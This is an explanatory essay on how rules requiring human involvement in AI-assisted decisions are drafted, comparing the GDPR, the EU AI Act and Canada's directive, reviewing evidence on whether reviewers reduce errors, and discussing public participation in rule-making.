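# Writing rules on when AI-assisted decisions need a human, with the people they affect

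## What a rule on human involvement has to settle

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person that an AI system makes, recommends or influences. For example, a lender's software scores a loan application, a recruiter's tool picks out the CVs worth reading, and a benefits office's model flags a claim as possible fraud. Rules on human involvement set out when a person must take part in such a decision and what that person must do. The European Union included one in its data protection law in 2016, Canada's federal government adopted another in 2019, and legislatures and regulators have written more since.

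Much of the demand for such rules comes from cases where software was wrong and nobody stopped it. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, cites two. In Britain, Post Office accounting software wrongly showed branch managers to be embezzling, and courts convicted more than 900 people. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an AI system to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly told more than 20,000 parents to repay large sums. The Dutch system had human oversight, so a rule that only required a person somewhere in the process would have changed little. Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

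Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that existing law already affects whether humans stay in a decision or drop out of it, often with poor results. A new rule therefore changes an arrangement that older law has shaped, sometimes by accident.

### The choices in every rule

Every rule needs a trigger, the kind of decision to which it applies. The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers decisions that produce "legal effects" for a person or affect that person in a similarly significant way. Canada's federal rule, the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, covers "administrative decisions", which officials take under legal powers and which affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples that include permits, benefits, entry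 to the country, public service appointments and the launch of an investigation into someone's conduct. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead lists areas in its Annex III, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A list is easier to apply than a general phrase but goes out of date sooner, while people will argue over what a general phrase covers. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, reports scholarly disputes about nearly every key term in the GDPR's version, including what counts as a "decision".

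A rule also has to set an influence threshold, which is how much the system must shape the decision before the rule applies. Canada sets it about as low as it can go. Under the Government of Canada's guide, a system is in scope once it shows an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. Automation that replaces no judgement is out of scope, such as calculating a cost, checking that the applicant has filled in every mandatory field, or applying an age limit of 18 already set by regulation. The scope therefore includes software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine has defined, but not software that sorts them by age and province under a statutory rule. At the high end, a threshold of "solely automated" covers a system only when no person plays a real part in the decision.

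The timing of human involvement matters as much. A person can act before the decision takes effect, or afterwards if the affected person asks (review on request). The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, regards oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before the output does harm (EDPS (2025)). But this oversight takes someone's time on every file. Review on request takes time only when someone asks, though the person the decision went against has to start it, and must first know that a machine was involved. Levitina argues that breaches become practically impossible to detect when affected people aren't told.

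A rule also has to describe the reviewer, the person who checks, makes or reconsiders the decision. The GDPR has very little on this, and in Levitina's reading it sets no quality requirements for the human part at all. The AI Act goes further by requiring an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). The April 2023 text of Canada's directive scales training to the stakes, from none for the most trivial decisions to recurring courses with proof of completion for the most serious.

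Finally, a rule has to settle what happens after a breach. A company that infringes the GDPR's provision on automated decisions risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Canadian directive, the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, can take measures against the institution or the officials responsible, but a rejected applicant has only the avenues of appeal that already existed. Any sanction also depends on somebody being able to detect the breach. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that a requirement nobody can check will not protect anyone. Checking human involvement mostly means checking records. *Human review*, part of the audit toolkit published by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, suggests that organisations log what each reviewer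 decided, including any override and the reasons for it.

### Duty, condition and remedy

Rule-makers have mainly treated human involvement as a duty, a condition for exempting a decision from stricter rules, or a remedy for people who object.

Canada's directive is the clearest example of a duty to involve a human. Before a department starts using a system, it must fill in a questionnaire that assigns the project one of four impact levels. For projects at the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

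| Impact level | Share of maximum risk score | Likely effects of the decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible, short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse, ongoing | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible, perpetual | A human must make the final decision |

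The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* calculates a project's level from points. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, and 41 more questions, about what the department has done to reduce the risks, carry up to 75. A department that earns at least 80% of those 75 points may deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a project with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it at level III, where a human must make the final decision. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is level II, where the system may decide alone. So for projects near the boundary, good paperwork on data quality and privacy can remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision. The tool also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer, which seems an odd default for a risk assessment.

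The government amended the directive in June 2025. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement for a human decision at levels III and IV. It added that people should review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override it. Departments should document the overrides, according to the draft.

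Article 22 of the GDPR treats human involvement as a condition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions if they rest "solely" on automated processing. This includes profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Although the paragraph is worded as a right, Levitina and most other commentators read it as a general prohibition. The paragraph does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

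The regime covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organisation that puts a person into the process leaves it altogether, prohibition and exceptions included. This gives organisations an incentive to find the least expensive human involvement that still counts. European data protection authorities anticipated this and took the view, in guidelines of 2017, that token involvement does not count. On their reading, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider information besides the system's output. In 2025 the EDPS still listed, among common wrong assumptions, the belief that no automated decision-making takes place once a human supervises the system.

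The condition has another drawback. A department that fails to involve a human under a duty like Canada's has broken one requirement, but a company that wrongly decides its reviewer counts under Article 22 may have had no lawful basis for automating the decision and may not have offered the safeguards that go with one. If the reviewer does count, the company may owe the applicant less information than if the decision were fully automated. Levitina warns that on a narrow reading of the GDPR, a firm with a human in the process need not tell people about the automation at all.

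Under the same article of the GDPR, an organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must lay down its own suitable safeguards. The article does not specify who should hear the challenge. Levitina argues that it cannot logically be another machine, which seems right, and adds that the person affected has no influence over the quality of the human review.

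### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act also imposes a duty, though a different one from Canada's. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, first requires the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the product or identify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

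The overseers must then be in a position to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, above all where the system makes recommendations for a human to act on;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
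- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to use these abilities on a given file. Nothing in its text plainly forbids a deployer from having a well-trained overseer, with full power to override the system, look at only one case in a hundred. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate.

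None of this binds lenders or employers yet. An amending law of July 2026 moved the start date for the systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out. The law also relaxed a related duty that matters for reviewers. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to support the development of that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level.

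### Statute, regulation and guidance

The legal force of this wording depends on the kind of document it is in. A legislature passes a statute. In many countries, an agency then writes regulations under it, which are also binding but can go only as far as the statute allows. Guidance is a regulator's published account of how it reads the law, and usually does not bind anyone by itself. An EU "regulation" such as the GDPR or the AI Act, however, is primary legislation, closer to a statute. Canada's directive does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It is an internal instruction that is mandatory for about 97 federal institutions and does not apply to private banks.

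Guidance can still matter a great deal. The word "meaningful" does not appear in Article 22. Regulators introduced it in the 2017 guidelines, and organisations have had to take it into account since. It is now in UK legislation. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The EU may also amend its text. In October 2026, member states agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, and according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks will start once the European Parliament has settled its own.

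### Who knows what

No single group can fill in all these blanks well. Practitioners, who make, review or manage the decisions, know how long a file really takes, which answers applicants tend to get wrong, and whether a manager disapproves of overrides. Regulators see complaints from many organisations and know which duties they can enforce. Lawyers know how a court is likely to read "solely", and how a client will change its process to get the reading that suits it. Affected people know what was missing from the file, how the refusal harmed them, and whether the letter made clear that they could object.

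Canada's questionnaire gives some credit for bringing these people together. It asks whom the department consulted, at what stage, and what it will do with the feedback. But consultation is worth only 10 of the 75 risk-reduction points, and a department needs 60 for the deduction, so a project can earn the full deduction from the other 65 points alone.

### A lender with 10,000 applications

An invented case shows how much a rule's effect can depend on a few words. A lender receives 10,000 applications a year from individuals. Software scores each one, then a loan officer sees the score, spends 90 seconds on the file, and agrees with the software 97% of the time. Over a year, the reviews take 250 hours, less than seven working weeks for one person, and the officer disagrees with the software 300 times.

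If the rule applies only to "solely automated" decisions, a literal reading excludes the lender, since a human handles every file. The 2017 guidelines make that reading harder to defend, but the lender can point to its 300 departures as proof that the officer has real authority. The lender's case would be weaker if an outside agency produced the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

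If the rule applies where there is no qualifying human involvement, the lender may or may not be covered. The UK's text works this way, as do California's regulations, which spell out what the human must know and do. Whether the lender is covered depends partly on whether the officer understands what the score measures and has time in 90 seconds to read anything else. The numbers do not settle this, since an agreement rate of 97% fits both an officer who checks carefully behind good software and one who clicks through without checking. The UK provision also makes the extent of profiling a factor, which counts against the lender because the score is profiling.

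Finally, suppose the rule applies whenever the system's output is more than a minor factor in the decision, a low threshold of the kind that has been at issue in Colorado. The lender would have little room to argue that it isn't covered, because the score is on every file and the outcome nearly always follows it. A more careful officer would not change that. To avoid the rule, the lender would have to make the score matter much less or stop showing it.

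## When human involvement counts as meaningful

Meaningful human involvement requires authority, competence and information beyond the system's output, as the 2017 guidelines recognised. In practice, the reviewer must also understand that output, have enough time, and be free to disagree without being penalised. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) borrows a similar list from Sterz and colleagues (2024), who add "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is trying to prevent harm.

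The EDPS also distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which someone takes an active part and improves the decisions, from "effective" oversight, which tangibly improves outcomes. The definitions overlap, but rule-writers have reason to treat the conditions for review separately from its results, because a reviewer with enough time, information and authority can still make decisions worse.

### Three difficult reviewers

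Suppose a loan officer may override any AI-generated score, but the officer's manager ranks staff by how many files they close. Agreeing with the score takes one click, while disagreeing takes ten minutes and a written explanation. The officer's involvement isn't meaningful, because the officer has formal authority to override the score but neither the time nor the freedom to do so.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management had set targets for volume. In Poland, job centre advisers could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from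 above. A rule that requires only "authority to change the decision" might not cover either practice. It would also have to prevent employers from penalising disagreement, directly or through targets. Time pressure is common even without such targets. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor at the school, points to overseers' tight schedules and large caseloads.

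It is harder to judge whether a reviewer's involvement is meaningful when they always agree because the system is usually right. The lender's 97% agreement rate was inconclusive for the same reason. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases.

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are checking the system's output by planting errors in it. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screeners whether they spotted them. If a reviewer agrees with the planted errors too, their involvement isn't meaningful, however good the system is. Reviewers can also record their own view before they see the system's, which makes their agreement more informative.

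A reviewer who sees only the score lacks the information to check it, and more time or seniority won't supply that information. A loan officer who sees "62 out of 100" can only accept it or guess. Showing the officer the data behind the score helps, but if someone mistyped the applicant's income, the data will include that error. To catch it, the officer needs information from outside the system, such as a payslip or what the applicant says they earn.

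Applicants deciding whether to ask for a review have a similar problem. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether consumers could spot errors in AI-assisted credit decisions. Its *Credit where credit is due* reports that the effect of an explanation depended on the kind of error. Listing the data the system had used made wrong inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. So a rule that just requires "more information" could make some mistakes harder to contest.

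### The assumptions the EDPS calls flawed

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers wrong or too optimistic, and illustrates each with a case or a study.

| Assumption | The EDPS's illustration |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
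| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when an AI gave them wrong suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's reoffending scores |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to alter the UK exam regulator's 2020 grading algorithm |
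| Humans and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system they had too little training on |
| Reviewers have suitable means to override | Polish job centre advisers could not easily assess the system's output |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Many oncologists lacked the time or understanding to challenge IBM Watson's advice |
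| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in reading risk scores for partner violence |
| Reviewers are able to do the task | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver watched television |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Robodebt staff worked to volume targets |

Most of the illustrations are failures that the EDPS chose to make a point, so they show that oversight can fail but not how often. Several come from driving and flying, where the operator may have only seconds to react, whereas a loan officer can return to a file later. The assumption about defects is probably the most awkward for rule-writers. A rule requiring reviewers could encourage an organisation to rely on them to catch errors, which would give it less reason to test the system properly.

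### What happens in experiments

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested human oversight in hiring and lending, two areas that many of these rules cover. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. They added numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

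In the main experiment, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The professionals' pay depended partly on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias over nationality remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. This is discouraging for the AI Act, which is meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the Act's approach as an attempt to "de-bias"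 oversight, but being aware of the risk did not de-bias the professionals here.

But even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by following either AI every time. By ignoring the system so often, they lost the benefit of its accuracy, but it still influenced them enough to pass on its bias.

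Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. When their company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first, and they wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. Being free to disagree with the AI makes little difference if reviewers see their job as representing the employer. The experiment was limited because it used a number-adding task instead of a real job and the professionals earned only a few euros. But they hired people or lent money for a living, unlike the participants in most studies of this kind.

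Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found people much more compliant. Their 528 participants screened CVs for 16 occupations, with four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and varied how strongly these favoured white or non-white candidates. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were still influenced by them in some circumstances.

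The task probably explains much of the difference from the Joint Research Centre's result. Wilson and colleagues deliberately used candidates of similar quality, so participants had little else to go on and lost nothing by following the AI. The HR and banking professionals had six characteristics to weigh and opinions about most of them. Preparation may also matter. Some of Wilson's participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Taking the test first could increase how often participants selected candidates who went against the stereotype by 13%.

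Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that selection was closer to gender parity when recruiters searched for candidates themselves than it would have been with the AI alone. They studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so 1 means parity. If the portal had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the AI's list and searched the CV database themselves, and 0.85 when they looked at the list and then searched as well.

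Most of that improvement came from the recruiters' own searches. The ratio was 0.79 among candidates they picked from the AI's list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards. Recruiters decided when to use the list, so the vacancies in each group may have differed in other ways, and gender parity doesn't show that they contacted the right people. Still, they could search a database of over 180,000 CVs and act on what they found, so they could do much more than accept or reject the AI's suggestions.

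Explanations have a mixed record. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 online participants made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus explanations about fairness. The explanations made the decisions fairer. However, the study was small, its participants were not parole officials, and its result conflicts with that of the clinician study in the EDPS's list.

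*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work on oversight consists of controlled studies in which people check outputs in artificial tasks, so all of this evidence needs some caution. Jobindex is a useful exception because its recruiters were doing their ordinary work.

### When review reduces errors

If the software in the earlier lender example gets 500 of the year's 10,000 applications wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of those errors, they correct 150 decisions. If they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct outputs, they add 190 errors. The lender would then make 540 wrong decisions, 40 more than without review.

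In general, if *E* of *N* outputs are wrong, reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturn a share *f* of the correct outputs, the number of errors left is

*E*(1 − *c*) + *f*(*N* − *E*).

Review helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, which means *cE* must be greater than *f*(*N* − *E*). The lender's software produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than 19 times the rate of wrongful overturning. At a wrongful overturning rate of 2%, reviewers must catch more than 38% of the errors.

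| Wrong outputs out of 10,000 | Share of errors caught | Share of correct outputs overturned | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 2% | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 500 | 30% | 1% | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| 500 | 60% | 2% | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 1,500 | 30% | 2% | 450 | 170 | 1,220 |
| 100 | 60% | 2% | 60 | 198 | 238 |

The same reviewers who add errors when checking the outputs of good software remove 280 errors when checking those of bad software. When only 100 outputs are wrong, even reviewers who catch 60% of them more than double the total number of errors. In practice, they would probably catch a smaller share, because people become less vigilant when errors are rare.

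Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, because every override either corrects an error or creates one. In the original example, 150 of the 340 overrides (44%) are right. These reviewers would still agree with the software 96.6% of the time.

Having the same reviewers check fewer files can help. Suppose the software refuses 3,000 applicants, and 300 of its 500 errors are among those refusals. If reviewers check only the refusals, and correct and introduce errors at the same rates as before, they correct 90 errors and add 54, leaving 464 overall. At 90 seconds a file, the work takes 75 hours instead of 250. The lender could also keep the 250 hours and have reviewers spend five minutes on each refusal, which might increase the share of errors they catch.

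Real lenders will struggle to measure these rates. They can see whether a borrower repays, but not whether a refused applicant would have. Planted errors and second opinions can give a rough estimate. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, which few people would accept. If all 340 overrides turned refusals into approvals, 150 people would get loans they could afford and 190 would get loans they could not. The lender, a debt charity and the applicants may well disagree about whether that is an improvement.

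### Green's argument that oversight rules can legitimise bad systems

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that they give a false sense of security and can make matters worse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Oversight policies allow governments to use algorithms that would otherwise seem too faulty or controversial, provided that a person oversees them.
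2. This protects people only if overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The algorithm's faults therefore go on harming people.
5. Meanwhile, the overseer's presence reassures courts and the public, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame when something goes wrong.

So the policies legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them. One of Green's examples is Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed this, partly because judges would keep their discretion over the sentence. But an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises, gives reason to doubt that discretion is enough. People decided pretrial cases with and without a risk score. The score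 didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably has held up fairly well, but it does not hold in every setting. Jobindex's recruiters improved on the AI's list, and the error calculation shows that even mediocre reviewers can help if the software is bad enough or the review is well targeted. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) argues that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. That is a good reason to send such cases to a person, but it does not establish how many errors the person will catch.

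Green's starting point also depends on what would happen without the policy. The policy does harm if it keeps in use a faulty algorithm that an agency would otherwise drop, but even weak oversight may be an improvement if the agency would otherwise run the algorithm with none. The argument is therefore most convincing where a government is still deciding whether to adopt a system, and less convincing for lenders and employers who will automate anyway.

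Blame is easier to deal with, because a rule can keep liability with the organisation whatever the reviewer did. The EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the whole system after a failure instead of scapegoating the operator.

People might also defend human involvement for reasons other than accuracy. A person refused a benefit may want somebody to listen and take responsibility for the decision, even if the outcome stays the same. That seems legitimate, and it supports a right to a hearing and an explanation. But it can't justify using a bad algorithm on the grounds that a reviewer will catch its mistakes.

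As an alternative, Green proposes "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight would work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. The weakness is that an agency keen on a system would produce the evidence for it, so the reviewers would need enough expertise, or outside help, to challenge it.

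### Evidence in a consultation

This means that people consulted on such a rule may sincerely ask for a safeguard that does not work. People turned down by a machine will often want a person to look at their case, and few would guess that human review could add more errors than it removes. Commenters in California asked for reviewers to have "time and resources", and Dutch respondents raised the problem of bias. Both points were sensible, but the drafters could not learn from either how many errors a reviewer would catch.

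Rule-writers can supply some of that evidence with the draft. They could run a trial with planted errors and publish the share of errors that reviewers caught and the share of overrides that were right. They could then ask people whether they still want the safeguard in that form. Practitioners and affected people can add evidence from their own experience of the process.

It helps to specify what the reviewer is there to prevent. The hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out the task, the risk of unfair discrimination and the outcomes to watch, such as the later job performance of those hired, before describing the AI system. Employers using the checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) report whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can correct outputs beyond a few predefined exceptions. An inspector could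 check these answers fairly easily, but an employer with all the right answers could still have reviewers who make decisions worse.

For that reason, a rule should probably also require some measurement of results. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases. A drafter could replace "a person must review every refusal" with something like "the lender must test each year how many errors its reviewers catch and how many of their overrides are right, and must change the process if review adds errors". Participants would still have to say which errors matter most, because a trial can't determine how many unaffordable loans are acceptable for each unfair refusal corrected.

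## What taking part in rule-making means, and the arguments for it

A regulator that asks people which errors matter most has let them into one part of a rule and kept the rest for itself. People call that participation, but they use the same word for a claimant filling in a survey and a union negotiating a clause line by line. It is more useful to define participation by what is still open when the participants arrive:

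- The question. Can they tell the regulator that it is asking about the wrong thing, such as reviewers' training when the real trouble is their targets?
- The text. Can they change the wording of the trigger or the influence threshold?
- The final choice. Does the rule need their agreement?
- The use of AI at all. Can they conclude that nobody should use a system for this kind of decision, with or without a reviewer?

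A regulator can open one of these to the people affected and close the others. People may be able to rewrite a draft but have no vote on it, or they may vote on a question they would never have asked. The question of whether to use AI at all is the easiest to close without anyone noticing, because a consultation on when AI-assisted decisions need a human rests on the assumption that there will be AI-assisted decisions.

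### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of participation, Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), has eight rungs, ranked by how much power they give citizens over the result. For rule-making, these reduce to four degrees, plus a bottom level that Arnstein did not count as participation.

| Arnstein's rungs | Arnstein's label | Degree | What it might look like for a rule on human involvement |
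|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation | None | A hand-picked customer panel signs a letter praising the draft |
| Informing | Tokenism | Being informed | The regulator publishes the finished rule with a leaflet |
| Consultation, placation | Tokenism | Being consulted | People comment on a draft, or sit on a committee that the regulator can overrule |
| Partnership | Citizen power | Drafting jointly | Claimants' groups and the agency negotiate the text |
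| Delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | Deciding | Affected people hold most of the votes on the rule |

Arnstein accepted that consultation could be a legitimate step, but called it a "window-dressing ritual" when officials offered nothing more, because they did not have to take any notice of what people said. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials called 300 residents to a meeting about a grant proposal that the residents had not helped to write. When the audience objected, the officials asked for a show of hands on each component, starting with a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. A regulator that asked the public whether important decisions should have "meaningful human involvement" would probably also find that almost everyone agreed.

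The main criticism of the ladder, made by Fung (2006) in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, is that Arnstein measured how much influence people had and also assumed that more was better. Fung argues that in some settings a consultative role suits the public better than control. This seems right, since a regulator that wants to know how long a file takes should ask reviewers but has no obvious reason to let them set their own workload. The degrees are still useful for describing how much influence people had. Fung would also ask who takes part and how they reach a view.

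Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, make a different complaint, based on health services. They argue that by looking only at power, Arnstein ignored the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals have, and the fact that some people value taking part for its own sake. Arnstein did anticipate one problem, that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. With rules on human involvement, for example, the loan officer and the refused applicant both lack power over the regulator but may want opposite things from it.

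### What surveys of AI projects have found

Most evidence on participation in AI concerns system design. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of those authors. They concluded that participation in the field was mostly consultative.

| What the projects did | Projects, out of 80 |
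|---|---|
| Let participants shape the user interface | 80 |
| Had project leads identify and choose most participants | 74 |
| Collected preferences or values, for example through interviews or surveys | 68 |
| Worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took participants' input on the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
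| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

The zero is partly a result of the method. As Delgado and colleagues note, these were "AI projects" from the start, and if participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would probably not have published a paper that the search could find. The other figures are harder to attribute to the method. Several interviewees said they had wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time and money, or worked for organisations that had already settled the main decisions.

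These figures describe work published by 2023, and later surveys don't show clearly whether practice has changed. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 projects and found that researchers still did most of the recruiting, mainly among a system's users and the workers who label its data. Some projects left out people affected less directly, such as the patients of healthcare workers who would use a tool. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, reports more encouraging figures. Of 131 projects, communities led 39, another 26 used co-design, and only 6 were public consultations. But Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, a requirement that would have excluded many of the 80, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show a trend.

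Repeated participation seems more common in design outside AI. *Participatory design* (Wacnik, Daly and Verma, 2024) reviewed 88 articles from across the design disciplines and found that people took part in several stages of the process in 65 of them. Of the 80 AI projects, 18 worked with the same participants more than once. That is a much smaller share, though the two measures aren't quite the same.

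### From designing systems to writing rules

Some of these findings carry over to rules better than others. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) draws on interviews with 18 people who turn participants' contributions into material for machine-learning systems. They struggled to fit messy accounts of people's circumstances into the structured data the systems need. Rule-making has an advantage here, because rules are written in sentences and people's accounts need less reworking. For example, a claimant's complaint that the refusal letter never mentioned a computer is already close to a rule requiring notice that one was used.

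A legislature can also forbid the use of AI for a kind of decision, an option none of the 80 projects allowed. An agency writing regulations under a statute often can't. An earlier version of the survey, Delgado, Yang and colleagues' *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), reports that public-sector interviewees faced the same limit because legislation had already mandated risk assessment tools, so participants could discuss how to use them but not whether to.

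Recruitment also differs, because design teams mostly choose whom to invite, while anyone may respond to a public comment process. But open processes aren't representative either. Fung observes that people who choose to attend open meetings tend to be richer, better educated and more opinionated than the rest of the population. A rule also applies to thousands of organisations, so those with money at stake have good reason to send a lawyer.

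Rule-making probably uses stand-ins in the same way the design projects did. In those projects, teachers spoke for children, and company employees spoke for the demographic groups they belonged to. A regulator that hears from a debt charity instead of people in debt is also using a stand-in. The charity may know more about how lenders behave than any one debtor does, because it has seen hundreds of cases, but it sees only the people who sought help.

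### The argument from knowledge

The most practical case for participation is that drafters need information which other people have:

1. Whether human involvement reduces errors depends on facts about the work, such as what a file leaves out and what happens to reviewers who disagree with the system.
2. Reviewers and affected people know many of these facts, and drafters often don't.
3. Participation brings the facts to drafters in time for them to use them.
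4. So participation makes the rule more likely to work.

The evidence on Robodebt and the Polish job centres supports the claim that such facts matter, since targets and disapproving managers made review ineffective there. It is also easy to believe that outsiders get them wrong. Arnstein describes planners in Denver who assumed that poor residents, overcharged by local shops, needed consumer education classes. The residents replied that the shops also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. Although the residents were only consulted, the planners dropped the classes and agreed to create new credit institutions instead.

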